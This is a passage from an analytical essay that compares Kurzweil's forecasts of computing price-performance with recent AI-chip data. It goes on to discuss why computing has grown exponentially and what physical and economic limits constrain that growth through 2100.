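Epoch AI's estimate avoids most of this trouble by measuring bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that can do either 100 trillion 16-bit operations or 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second has the same total, 1.6 × 10^15, at either precision.

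Designers have also favored AI arithmetic over other uses. On NVIDIA chips with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit performance per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year, a doubling every 14 years. Memory improved slowly too, which matters because faster arithmetic does little for a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. On these chips, memory per dollar grew by about 9% a year, and the speed at which data can move between memory and processor, per dollar, grew by about 8% a year.

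### The 2023 milestone

On Kurzweil's 2005 curve, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. Based on Epoch AI's figures, AI chips bought in the last quarter of 2025 provided an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. For $1,000, that is 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

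That is about 1/57 of the milestone, nearly three years after the curve's date for reaching it. In early 2023, the average chip was at about 1/140. Closing a 57-fold gap takes 5.8 doublings, so at 1.7 years each, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps around the end of 2035. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate gives dates from about 2034 to 2039.

The curve had reached about 10^17 cps per $1,000 by the end of 2025, and it passed the level of today's average AI chip in 2017. The lag is also longer in years than the curve would suggest, because a 57-fold rise takes ten years at the present pace, compared with five and a half on the curve. If price-performance kept doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, Kurzweil's figure for the whole human race, in about 2092 instead of 2049.

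Several choices in this test could be made differently, and some of them help Kurzweil:

- His chart plots the best machines, not the average purchase. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, comes to 4.5 × 10^14 cps for $1,000 and is 22 times short. Its price, however, is Google's own cost of obtaining the chip. An outside customer would probably pay more.
- Counting 4-bit operations would halve the shortfall, and counting 32-bit operations would quadruple it.
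- US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2025. If the $1,000 on the chart means 2005 dollars, the average chip is about 34 times short, which brings the date forward by a little over a year.

Even if we count 4-bit operations on the best chip and measure prices in 2005 dollars, the forecast is nearly seven times too high. Kurzweil's hundredfold allowance for neural-net calculations should not make up the difference either. AI chips are designed for neural networks, so a count of their 8-bit operations already includes most of the savings from simpler arithmetic.

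Other omissions make the real shortfall larger. Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which programs rarely reach. Its prices cover the chip or the card that carries it, but not the rest of the server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar series, also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, whereas Nordhaus tried to include running costs. Leaving out electricity overstates the level of price-performance but probably not its growth, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt rose faster than performance per dollar.

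Kurzweil's own numbers give much the same result. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) ended his chart with a Google computer that did 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is short of the projection by a factor of 77. He then mentioned a new NVIDIA chip that did half a trillion calculations per second. He didn't say "per dollar" for this chip, but the 75-quadrillion-fold growth since 1939 that he quoted is only correct if he meant that. If so, the shortfall was about twentyfold in 2024. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an online essay that uses the data in his latest book, also puts the 2023 shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

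In that book, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005 and that progress has "kept on schedule". That gain, over about 18 years, fits the straight line he now draws, but his 2005 formula called for a gain of around 220,000-fold by 2023. Slower growth therefore accounts for a factor of about 20 in his shortfall. The remaining factor of four arises because his 2005 curve was already about four times higher than his newer data imply for that year. Inflation may explain some of this difference, because the newer data are in 2023 dollars.

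The 2005 book also contains a more cautious forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, while the formula in his appendix reaches that level by the end of 2025. By 2032 the forecast and the formula differ by a factor of about 150, which is close to his neural-net allowance, and that may explain the difference. If AI chips keep doubling every 1.7 years, they will reach 10^17 cps in about 2041, so even the cautious forecast looks roughly a decade too early.

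### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Price-performance is only one of the reasons that AI projects have more computing than they used to. Training compute, the total number of operations that go into training an AI model, is the product of four things:

training compute = money spent on chips × speed per dollar × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose that training compute grows about fivefold a year and speed per dollar about 1.5-fold. Longer runs, better use of chips and higher spending must then supply the remaining factor of about 3.4 a year. Over five years, training compute would rise around 3,000-fold, but cheaper computing would account for only a factor of about seven. Longer runs and better use of chips can help for a while, but no program can exceed a chip's peak speed, and a run that lasted many years would be out of date before it finished. Most of the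 factor of 3.4 therefore has to come from higher spending.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite somewhat slower growth in AI's demand for computing, with a doubling every six to ten months, or 2.3-fold to fourfold growth a year. Dividing by the yearly gain in speed per dollar leaves a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which is also well above any estimate of the growth in speed per dollar.

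Epoch AI's figures for chip spending add up to $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose about 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so customers bought about 40 times as much computing power in the later quarter. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for a quarter of that growth and higher spending for the rest.

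In Moravec's account, falling spending per machine cancelled out the gains in price-performance from 1960 to 1990. Since 2023, rising budgets have instead added to those gains. Kurzweil's curve for what $1,000 buys rises only about eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The computing power sold each quarter grew much faster than that, even though price-performance fell further behind the curve.

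The missed milestone therefore matters less to a large company than to someone with $1,000 to spend. At the average price of late 2025, chips with a combined peak of 10^16 cps, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, cost about $57,000. The $60 billion customers spent that quarter bought roughly 10^22 cps, a million times as much.

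## Why has computing grown exponentially?

Customer spending may also help explain why computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil argues that people use today's computers to design better ones, and that growing budgets speed this up. Other explanations include manufacturing experience, the targets the chip industry sets itself, and the growing number of researchers. These explanations imply different outcomes if spending stops growing.

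### Kurzweil's feedback loop

Kurzweil calls his explanation the law of accelerating returns. The mathematical version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses V for computing power per unit of cost and W for "world knowledge" about how to build computers. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c1 × W

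dW/dt = c2 × V

Here dW/dt is the speed at which W grows, and c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting for V gives dW/dt = c1c2W, so knowledge grows by a constant percentage, and computing power grows with it:

W = W0 × e^(c1c2t)

W0 is the starting level of knowledge. If c1c2 is 0.35 a year, both quantities double about every two years indefinitely.

This is ordinary exponential growth, without the upward bend. To get the bend, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they also grow exponentially, at a rate c4. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

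N = c3 × e^(c4t)

dW/dt = c1c2c3 × e^(c4t) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is c1c2c3 × e^(c4t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W0 × exp[(c1c2c3/c4) × (e^(c4t) − 1)]

(The formula in the 2001 essay has an exponent that rises with the square of time. That makes the growth rate rise in a straight line, so it is not a double exponential.)

Stronger feedback would make W grow faster than exponentially. Suppose dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1. If a is 2 and W starts at 1, then W = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time and W becomes infinite at t = 1. For any a above 1, W becomes infinite at t = 1/[(a − 1) × W0^(a−1)], where W0 is the starting value of W.

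Doubling times also shrink in a double exponential, but not fast enough for this to happen. In the simplest case, W = exp(e^t), the nth doubling takes about 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so W is finite at every date.

Kurzweil rejects the infinite form because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data match a double exponential. He proposes a milder extra term, W × log W, which leads to a double exponential. He bases it on an analogy with a network whose value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. His argument from the data is weak, though, because a curve that reaches infinity in finite time fitted about as well as a double exponential when Nagy and colleagues compared the two in 2011.

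### What the model takes for granted

The simple model gives exponential growth only because the feedback has an exponent of exactly 1. With an exponent of 1/2, W would grow as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would keep falling. Kurzweil calls his first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. But a less conservative assumption would raise the exponent above 1 and bring back the infinity he rejects.

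He also has no measure of knowledge apart from computing power. His evidence for the feedback is a set of examples, such as the software that engineers use to design chips. These are convincing for recent decades, but it is much harder to see how the adding machines of 1910 helped anyone design those of 1930.

The claim about resources is easier to check. In the model, the growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as resources do. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold each century, or 1.2% a year, so resources should also have grown by 1.2% a year. He puts spending on computing at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At that rate, spending would have been roughly $280 billion in 1900, but the industry then consisted of mechanical calculators and tabulators. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, and the growth rate of computing did not keep up.

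### One technology generation after another

The equations don't include relays or transistors. To explain how growth outlasts any one component, Kurzweil adds that each technology generation follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the method runs out of potential. A new generation then takes over, so a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He claimed in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that adding more machines to the chart makes this "cascade" clearer.

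For the later changes, a replacement was already available. The transistor was invented in about 1947, and computers built with it appear in Nordhaus's list from 1956. The integrated circuit was invented in about 1958, and microprocessors followed in 1971. Engineers therefore had about nine years to develop the transistor before it took over, and about 13 to develop the integrated circuit.

If the S-curves set the pace, however, progress should have slowed before each change of component and recovered after it. Nordhaus's estimates don't show this pattern. The cost of computing fell almost as fast in the decade from 1955 as in the one before, with no sign that progress in vacuum tubes had levelled off. The slowest postwar decade began in 1975, when microprocessors were already on sale, and progress recovered sharply after 1985, in the middle of the integrated-circuit generation. Ten-year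 averages could hide a brief plateau, but the estimates still count against the idea that changes of component set the pace.

The 1944 break that Nordhaus found fits the scheme only in part. It coincides with the move to electronic machines, so a new component can evidently change the pace. But by his figures, mechanical calculators had barely improved for four decades, and no new technology replaced them in that time. The parts were available, since telephone exchanges used relays and radios used vacuum tubes by the 1920s. Until the Second World War, probably few customers needed enough calculation to pay for an electronic machine.

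In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The chips behind the recent growth in AI computing are still silicon integrated circuits, though with a different design and simpler arithmetic. Computing kept growing without the new technology he expected, but more slowly than his curve.

Research on other technologies raises doubts about S-curves in general. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review cases in which a technology seemed to level off, including a temporary plateau in a method of aligning the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips. They conclude that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves. This is consistent with Kurzweil's view that the long trend persists, but it reduces the need for a succession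 of generations to explain that trend. Their long trend also has a constant percentage rate of improvement, not an accelerating one.

### Exponential growth is common, but computing is fast

Many technologies improve exponentially. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with 62 technologies. Computing has improved unusually fast.

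The cost of beer has also changed exponentially, even though beer doesn't help anyone design better breweries. This makes it harder to attribute computing's exponential growth to computers helping to design better computers. Kurzweil extends his law to all technology, on the grounds that each advance provides tools for the next. That broader version may well be true, but it doesn't explain why computing has improved so much faster than brewing.

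Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies that together cover 97% of US patents granted from 1976 to 2015. Measured rates were available for only 30 technologies. Among those 30, technologies whose patents were more central in the citation network had improved faster, so Singh and colleagues used centrality to estimate the rest. The rates in the table are log rates, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

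| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time | Gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years | 3 times |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years | 13 times |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years | 34 times |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years | 200 times |
| Average of all 1,757 | 19.2% | 3.6 years | 2,200 times |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5% | 1.9 years | 2.2 million times |
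| Fibre-optic transmission | 44.9% | 1.5 years | 63 million times |

Only 201 of the technologies improve faster than integrated circuits, and more than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year. The 20 fastest all involve software, with estimated rates of up to 229% a year. These estimates are less reliable because few people have measured software performance over long periods.

Research effort explains little of why some technologies improve faster than others. The number of patents in a field, a rough proxy for effort, accounts for about 2% of the variation in rates of improvement. Properties of the technology itself probably matter more, such as how much it gains from being made smaller or how much engineers can change one part without redesigning the others.

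### Learning by making

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell in a regular way as the factory built more of them. Workers gained experience, wasted less material and got better tools, as Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, recount. Wright's law, the general version, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

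C = C0 × P^(−w)

C0 is the cost of the first unit, P is the number made so far, and w measures how quickly cost falls as P grows. If w is 0.32, each doubling of P cuts the cost by 20%.

Wright's law has no time variable, but it yields exponential progress whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, the logarithm of cost falls by w × r, where w is the exponent in Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies. Wright's law therefore fitted the record only slightly better than an exponential trend in time.

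The two laws make different predictions if production slows. A trend in time would continue, while under Wright's law progress would slow too. Past data rarely show which is right, because production has seldom stopped growing. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that causation could also run the other way, because people buy more of something when it becomes cheaper.

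The Second World War provides a partial test of whether producing more lowers costs, since the US military ordered weapons because it was fighting, not because they had become cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and progress independent of it contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If computing is similar, a halt in the growth of production would slow the trend but not stop it.

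A rough calculation suggests that how quickly AI computing gets cheaper could depend heavily on chip sales. The total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year. If experience in making chips explained all of the gain in performance per dollar, each doubling of total computing power would cut the cost of computing by about 28%. The cost would then fall tenfold by the time the total had grown roughly 120-fold. That would take about six years at the present pace, but twelve if the total grew by only 50% a year.

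### The industry's own target

Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Firms that make chips, equipment and software need to know when the next generation will arrive, and a company that falls behind the expected pace risks losing customers. A shared schedule could therefore keep progress close to a doubling every two years.

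Kurzweil thinks there must be a deeper cause, and this is plausible because computing had been improving rapidly for two decades when Moore described his law in 1965, and many other technologies improve exponentially without a famous target. Using Moore's law as a schedule may explain why chip density improved so regularly, but it doesn't explain why it improved so fast, since a schedule can't make an impossible goal possible.

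As the goal got harder, firms spent more and kept the same pace, as we would expect if they were working to a schedule.

### More researchers for the same pace

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth in chip density with the research behind it. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of about 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment by the wages of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, a figure unchanged in the 2020 journal version, while they assumed density grew at a steady log rate of 35% a year.

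The test also applies to Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to the resources devoted to computing. If we measure those resources by chip research, the 18-fold increase should have made transistor density grow 18 times as fast, doubling about every six weeks by 2014. Density still doubled about every two years. Chip research is only part of what Kurzweil means by resources, but it is the part that most directly produces knowledge of how to build computers.

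The increase is large however research is counted, but its exact size varies. Counting only the share of each firm's research that appears, from its patents, to be about semiconductors reduces the increase to eightfold, while a broader count gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel is a poor guide to the industry because it did only 0.4% of the research in 1971.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did, and it would be odd to expect the same number of people to manage it. The objection to the word is fair, because whether ideas have become harder to find depends on whether an idea means a fixed percentage increase or a fixed number of transistors. Still, keeping the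 percentage growth rate constant took ever more researchers, which is the relevant fact for anyone extrapolating that rate.

Bloom and colleagues describe this with an equation in which progress makes further progress more difficult:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly returns diminish. For chips β is 0.2, the lowest positive value in the study, compared with 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Although returns diminished slowly in chips, research productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded research so much.

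This explains why computing is unusual better than the feedback loop does. Chips improve readily with research, and demand for them was strong enough to fund research that grew by nearly 7% a year. Dividing 7% by 0.2 gives the observed growth of 35%.

In this equation, exponential growth also depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow. If that number had stopped growing in 2014, the equation implies that the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four after about 14 years, and to more than seven after 40. This would happen even without a physical barrier, because the same number of people would achieve a smaller percentage gain each year.

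Kurzweil expects machines to take over the research. Suppose computers did all of it, spending on them stayed constant, and A stood for the computing power a fixed sum buys. Then S would be proportional to A, and the equation would become dA/dt = constant × A^(2−β). With β at 0.2, the exponent is 1.8, which gives the explosive growth that Kurzweil rejects. With the economy-wide value of 3.4, the exponent is −1.4, and percentage growth would fall steadily even with machines doing the research. The low value of β comes from 43 years in which people did the research and built new factories to use the results. If machines did the research, using the results would still have to wait for new factories.

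## Can the growth last until 2100?

Even if machines did all the research, chips would still need factories, electricity and buyers, and physical limits would still rule out the last decades of Kurzweil's curve. Slower growth could stay within those limits until 2100, but it would need a replacement for today's chip technology, probably by about 2050. The rapid rise in AI spending will have to slow much sooner.

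### Three lines to 2100

At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10^14 cps, counting 8-bit operations. The table projects that figure to 2100 at three growth rates and also shows Kurzweil's published curve.

| Assumption | cps for $1,000 in 2100 | Gain after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve as published | 10^58 | 10^41 |
| The curve's growth, starting from the actual level | 10^56 | 10^41 |
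| Doubling every 1.7 years | 10^27 | 10^13 |
| Doubling every five years | 5 × 10^18 | 30,000 |

Starting from the actual level lowers Kurzweil's result by less than three orders of magnitude, while replacing his accelerating growth with a constant doubling time lowers it by another 28 orders of magnitude. The result is also sensitive to small changes in that doubling time. The 1.7-year figure comes from Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, which gives a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Across that interval, the 2100 figure ranges from 10^24 to 10^30.

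Doubling every five years means growth of 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton found the same rate for 2015–2022 when they weighted graphics chips by their share of the largest supercomputers, so this slowdown has a recent precedent. At that rate, $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil estimates for one human brain in about 2055. In 2100 it would buy only a 20-millionth of his estimate for the human race.

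### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

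The heat arises because information cannot vanish. If it leaves the parts of the computer that store data, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. Ordinary logic gates constantly lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

NVIDIA's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation involves many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests that a circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation, the H100 would use about 50,000 times the minimum energy.

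Landauer's limit is a serious problem for Kurzweil's curve. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. If each calculation erased only one bit, the computing that $1,000 would buy on the curve would need all of that electricity by 2063 and the output of 170 billion Suns by 2100.

Reversible computing could avoid the limit, because Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. An operation is reversible if its outputs determine its inputs. One example is the Toffoli gate, which has three input bits and three output bits. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because the gate also outputs those two bits.

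Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be built from reversible steps. In principle, a reversible circuit draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns it afterwards. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that engineers have built electronic circuits of this kind and that they waste considerably less energy. A real machine would still always give off some heat, because correcting errors means erasing bits. Today's chips discharge their transistors quickly, which turns most of the stored energy into heat. Changing that would require a substantial redesign.

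*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as in the long-run trend, it would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how many bits a chip discards in each calculation. Since 2000, efficiency has doubled only about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the same gains would take 26 to 103 years.

### Lloyd's limit

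Reversible computing would not remove every limit. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if all of its energy went into computing. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The maximum number of operations per second is therefore:

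2E/πħ

By E = mc^2, a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing that energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

If $1,000 buys one kilogram of computer, which is about right for a laptop, Kurzweil's curve passes the limit in about 2090. For the curve to hold in 2100, $1,000 would have to buy 42,000 tonnes of matter, all computing at the maximum rate. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second. If it weighs about a kilogram with its board and cooling, and each operation counts as several thousand logical steps, it is about 32 orders of magnitude short of the limit.

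Nobody is likely to build a machine that comes near this limit. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates a maximum of about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. If such a machine had 10^23 bits of memory, copying them out at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

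The table shows when each line would reach these levels.

| Computing for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 cps (all of today's electricity, at one erased bit per calculation) | 2063 | 2132 | 2340 |
| 10^40 cps (a kilogram of ordinary matter) | 2075 | 2171 | 2450 |
| 5 × 10^50 cps (a kilogram of matter, using all its energy) | 2090 | 2232 | 2630 |

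Neither of the slower lines gets near these limits this century, but engineering could still stop them much earlier.

### What today's chips can still gain

Nearly all processors use a kind of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient these circuits could become by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

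energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage^2)

Neither the energy used by the transistors nor the energy used by the wires can fall very far. A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, and making it reliable probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. The capacitance of a given length of wire, which determines how much charge it needs, has barely changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would help most, because the energy lost in the wires is proportional to the voltage squared. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would reduce those losses 12-fold, but below about 0.2 volts, leakage from the transistors tends to cancel the savings.

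Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all these quantities and got a central estimate of 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, CMOS will reach the central estimate in the early 2040s, about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. The range gives dates from about 2037 to 2049.

Under current plans, smaller transistors won't help much. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrink equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many will fit in the same area. At the old pace of Moore's law, the number would grow more than 100-fold over those 15 years.

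Efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free and efficiency rose 207-fold, the same work would cost about $15 instead of $33,000, a 2,300-fold drop. If computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, the cost would fall that much in 19 years.

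Kurzweil's chart counts only the price of the machine, so the line could keep rising even after electricity became the main cost. At the central limit for CMOS, the $1,000 machine of 2100 on the 1.7-year line would use about half the electricity the world generates today. On the five-year line it would use only 4.3 kilowatts, but its electricity would still cost about $19,000 over five years. Both lines therefore need either much cheaper electricity or a successor to CMOS.

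A successor to CMOS is possible. The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, carbon nanotubes, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory, and computing has changed components several times before. But none of these alternatives has replaced CMOS in AI chips so far, and nobody can yet say how much cheaper they would make computing.

### Memory, electricity and buildings

Companies that build data centres already face shortages. The credit-rating agency Moody's reports that customers have reserved nearly all the AI memory due to be made in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. The developers of several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power.

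Microsoft's chief financial officer said that delays at outside suppliers of capacity had affected the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026, and that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Shortages like these usually delay growth rather than end it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that companies can build a data centre that uses a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, in roughly two years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

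### Why spending must slow

In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. That was 77% more than in 2025. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and if the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach a tenth of that in about five years. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their latest plans at $720–740 billion and finds that they spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

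Analysts already expect slower growth. Their consensus is that the four companies will spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, about 42% more than in 2026, as the investment bank Jefferies reports in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects spending growth for a wider group of nine American and Chinese companies to fall from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

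The spending is also getting harder to fund. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one big data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months.

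Such expectations have been too low before. The four companies' plans for 2026 rose by about $90 billion after January, and TrendForce recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50%. The date of the slowdown is therefore uncertain. Even if growth slowed to 42% a year after 2027, spending would still reach a tenth of world output in the mid-2030s. Spending could keep growing that fast for much longer only if the world economy grew far faster than it does now.

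A slowdown in spending would affect AI projects before it affected Kurzweil's chart. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. With flat budgets and runs of the same length, training compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. At the present rate, it would double every 1.7 years. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020. Chips might also get cheaper more slowly, since manufacturing experience and research both depend on sales.

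### The S-curve objection

Critics of Kurzweil argue that all growth of this kind eventually levels off. The physicist Theodore Modis, who forecasts by fitting S-curves to historical data, holds that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential that continues indefinitely. In the standard S-curve, growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − X/K)

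If computing follows a logistic curve, its growth rate is only 1% below its initial value when computing reaches 1% of its ceiling, and only 10% below when it reaches 10%. Epoch AI's interval for recent growth is too wide for us to detect a 10% slowdown. With an initial doubling time of 1.7 years, computing would then climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about 11 years.

The critics are surely right that growth has a ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about how high it is. A ceiling 1,000 times higher would delay the levelling-off by 17 years. To forecast when growth will level off, the critics need evidence from engineering or economics.

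Kurzweil (2007) argues that growth can continue through his succession of S-curves, because pressure to develop the next technology builds as the current one nears its end. He accepts that there are ultimate limits but calls them "not very limiting". For example, he says a cubic inch of carbon-nanotube circuitry would have 100 billion times the computing power of a human brain.

By his estimate for the brain, that is 10^27 cps, which his curve reaches for $1,000 in about 2051. If a cubic inch of the circuitry cost $1,000, his example would allow accelerating growth for about 25 years after the end of 2025, not the 75 needed to reach 2100. On the 1.7-year line, growth would last until about 2098. The circuitry would also have to be almost entirely reversible. If it erased one bit per calculation, a cubic inch would give off nearly three megawatts of heat, as much power as almost 3,000 American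 homes use.

His reply is also weaker for nearer limits. In the same talk, he cited the chip industry's roadmap and expected that by about 2020, $1,000 of conventional chips would provide enough computing to simulate a whole brain. At the end of 2025, AI chips were still short of his estimate by a factor of 57, even though no limit in fundamental physics had held them back.

### Which decades the evidence covers

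The evidence is best for the years up to about 2030, because companies have already published budgets, reserved memory and started building. From then until the 2040s, forecasters can use estimates of how much CMOS can still improve, although those estimates differ by a factor of 25 within one standard deviation.

Physics provides almost the only evidence about the second half of the century. It rules out Kurzweil's curve by about 2090, and probably decades earlier, because a machine anywhere near the absolute limit would be almost impossible to control. Physical limits would allow $1,000 to buy either 10^19 or 10^27 cps in 2100. Which is right depends mainly on whether something replaces CMOS, and how soon.

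## Why does steady exponential growth take people by surprise?

An exponential trend gives useful warning only if people expect it to continue. Kurzweil (2005) argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that most people instead take an "intuitive linear" view, expecting progress to add the same amount each year when it actually multiplies by the same factor.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that people project growth in a straight line because any exponential looks almost straight over a short stretch, and they remember the most recent stretch best. A line drawn along the curve's present slope is only 15% too low after one doubling time, but too low by a factor of 22 after seven.

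He gives the example of a lake owner who worries about lily pads, which double in number every few days. For months the owner sees only tiny patches. When less than 1% of the lake is covered, he leaves for a few weeks' holiday. The pads double seven times while he is away, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead.

The story depends on the owner never measuring the pads. If the pads double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month. When they cover 1% of a one-hectare lake, they cover 100 square metres, so a month earlier they covered about a tenth of a square metre, which is roughly one pad. An owner who had recorded both areas would have seen how fast the pads were spreading and stayed at home.

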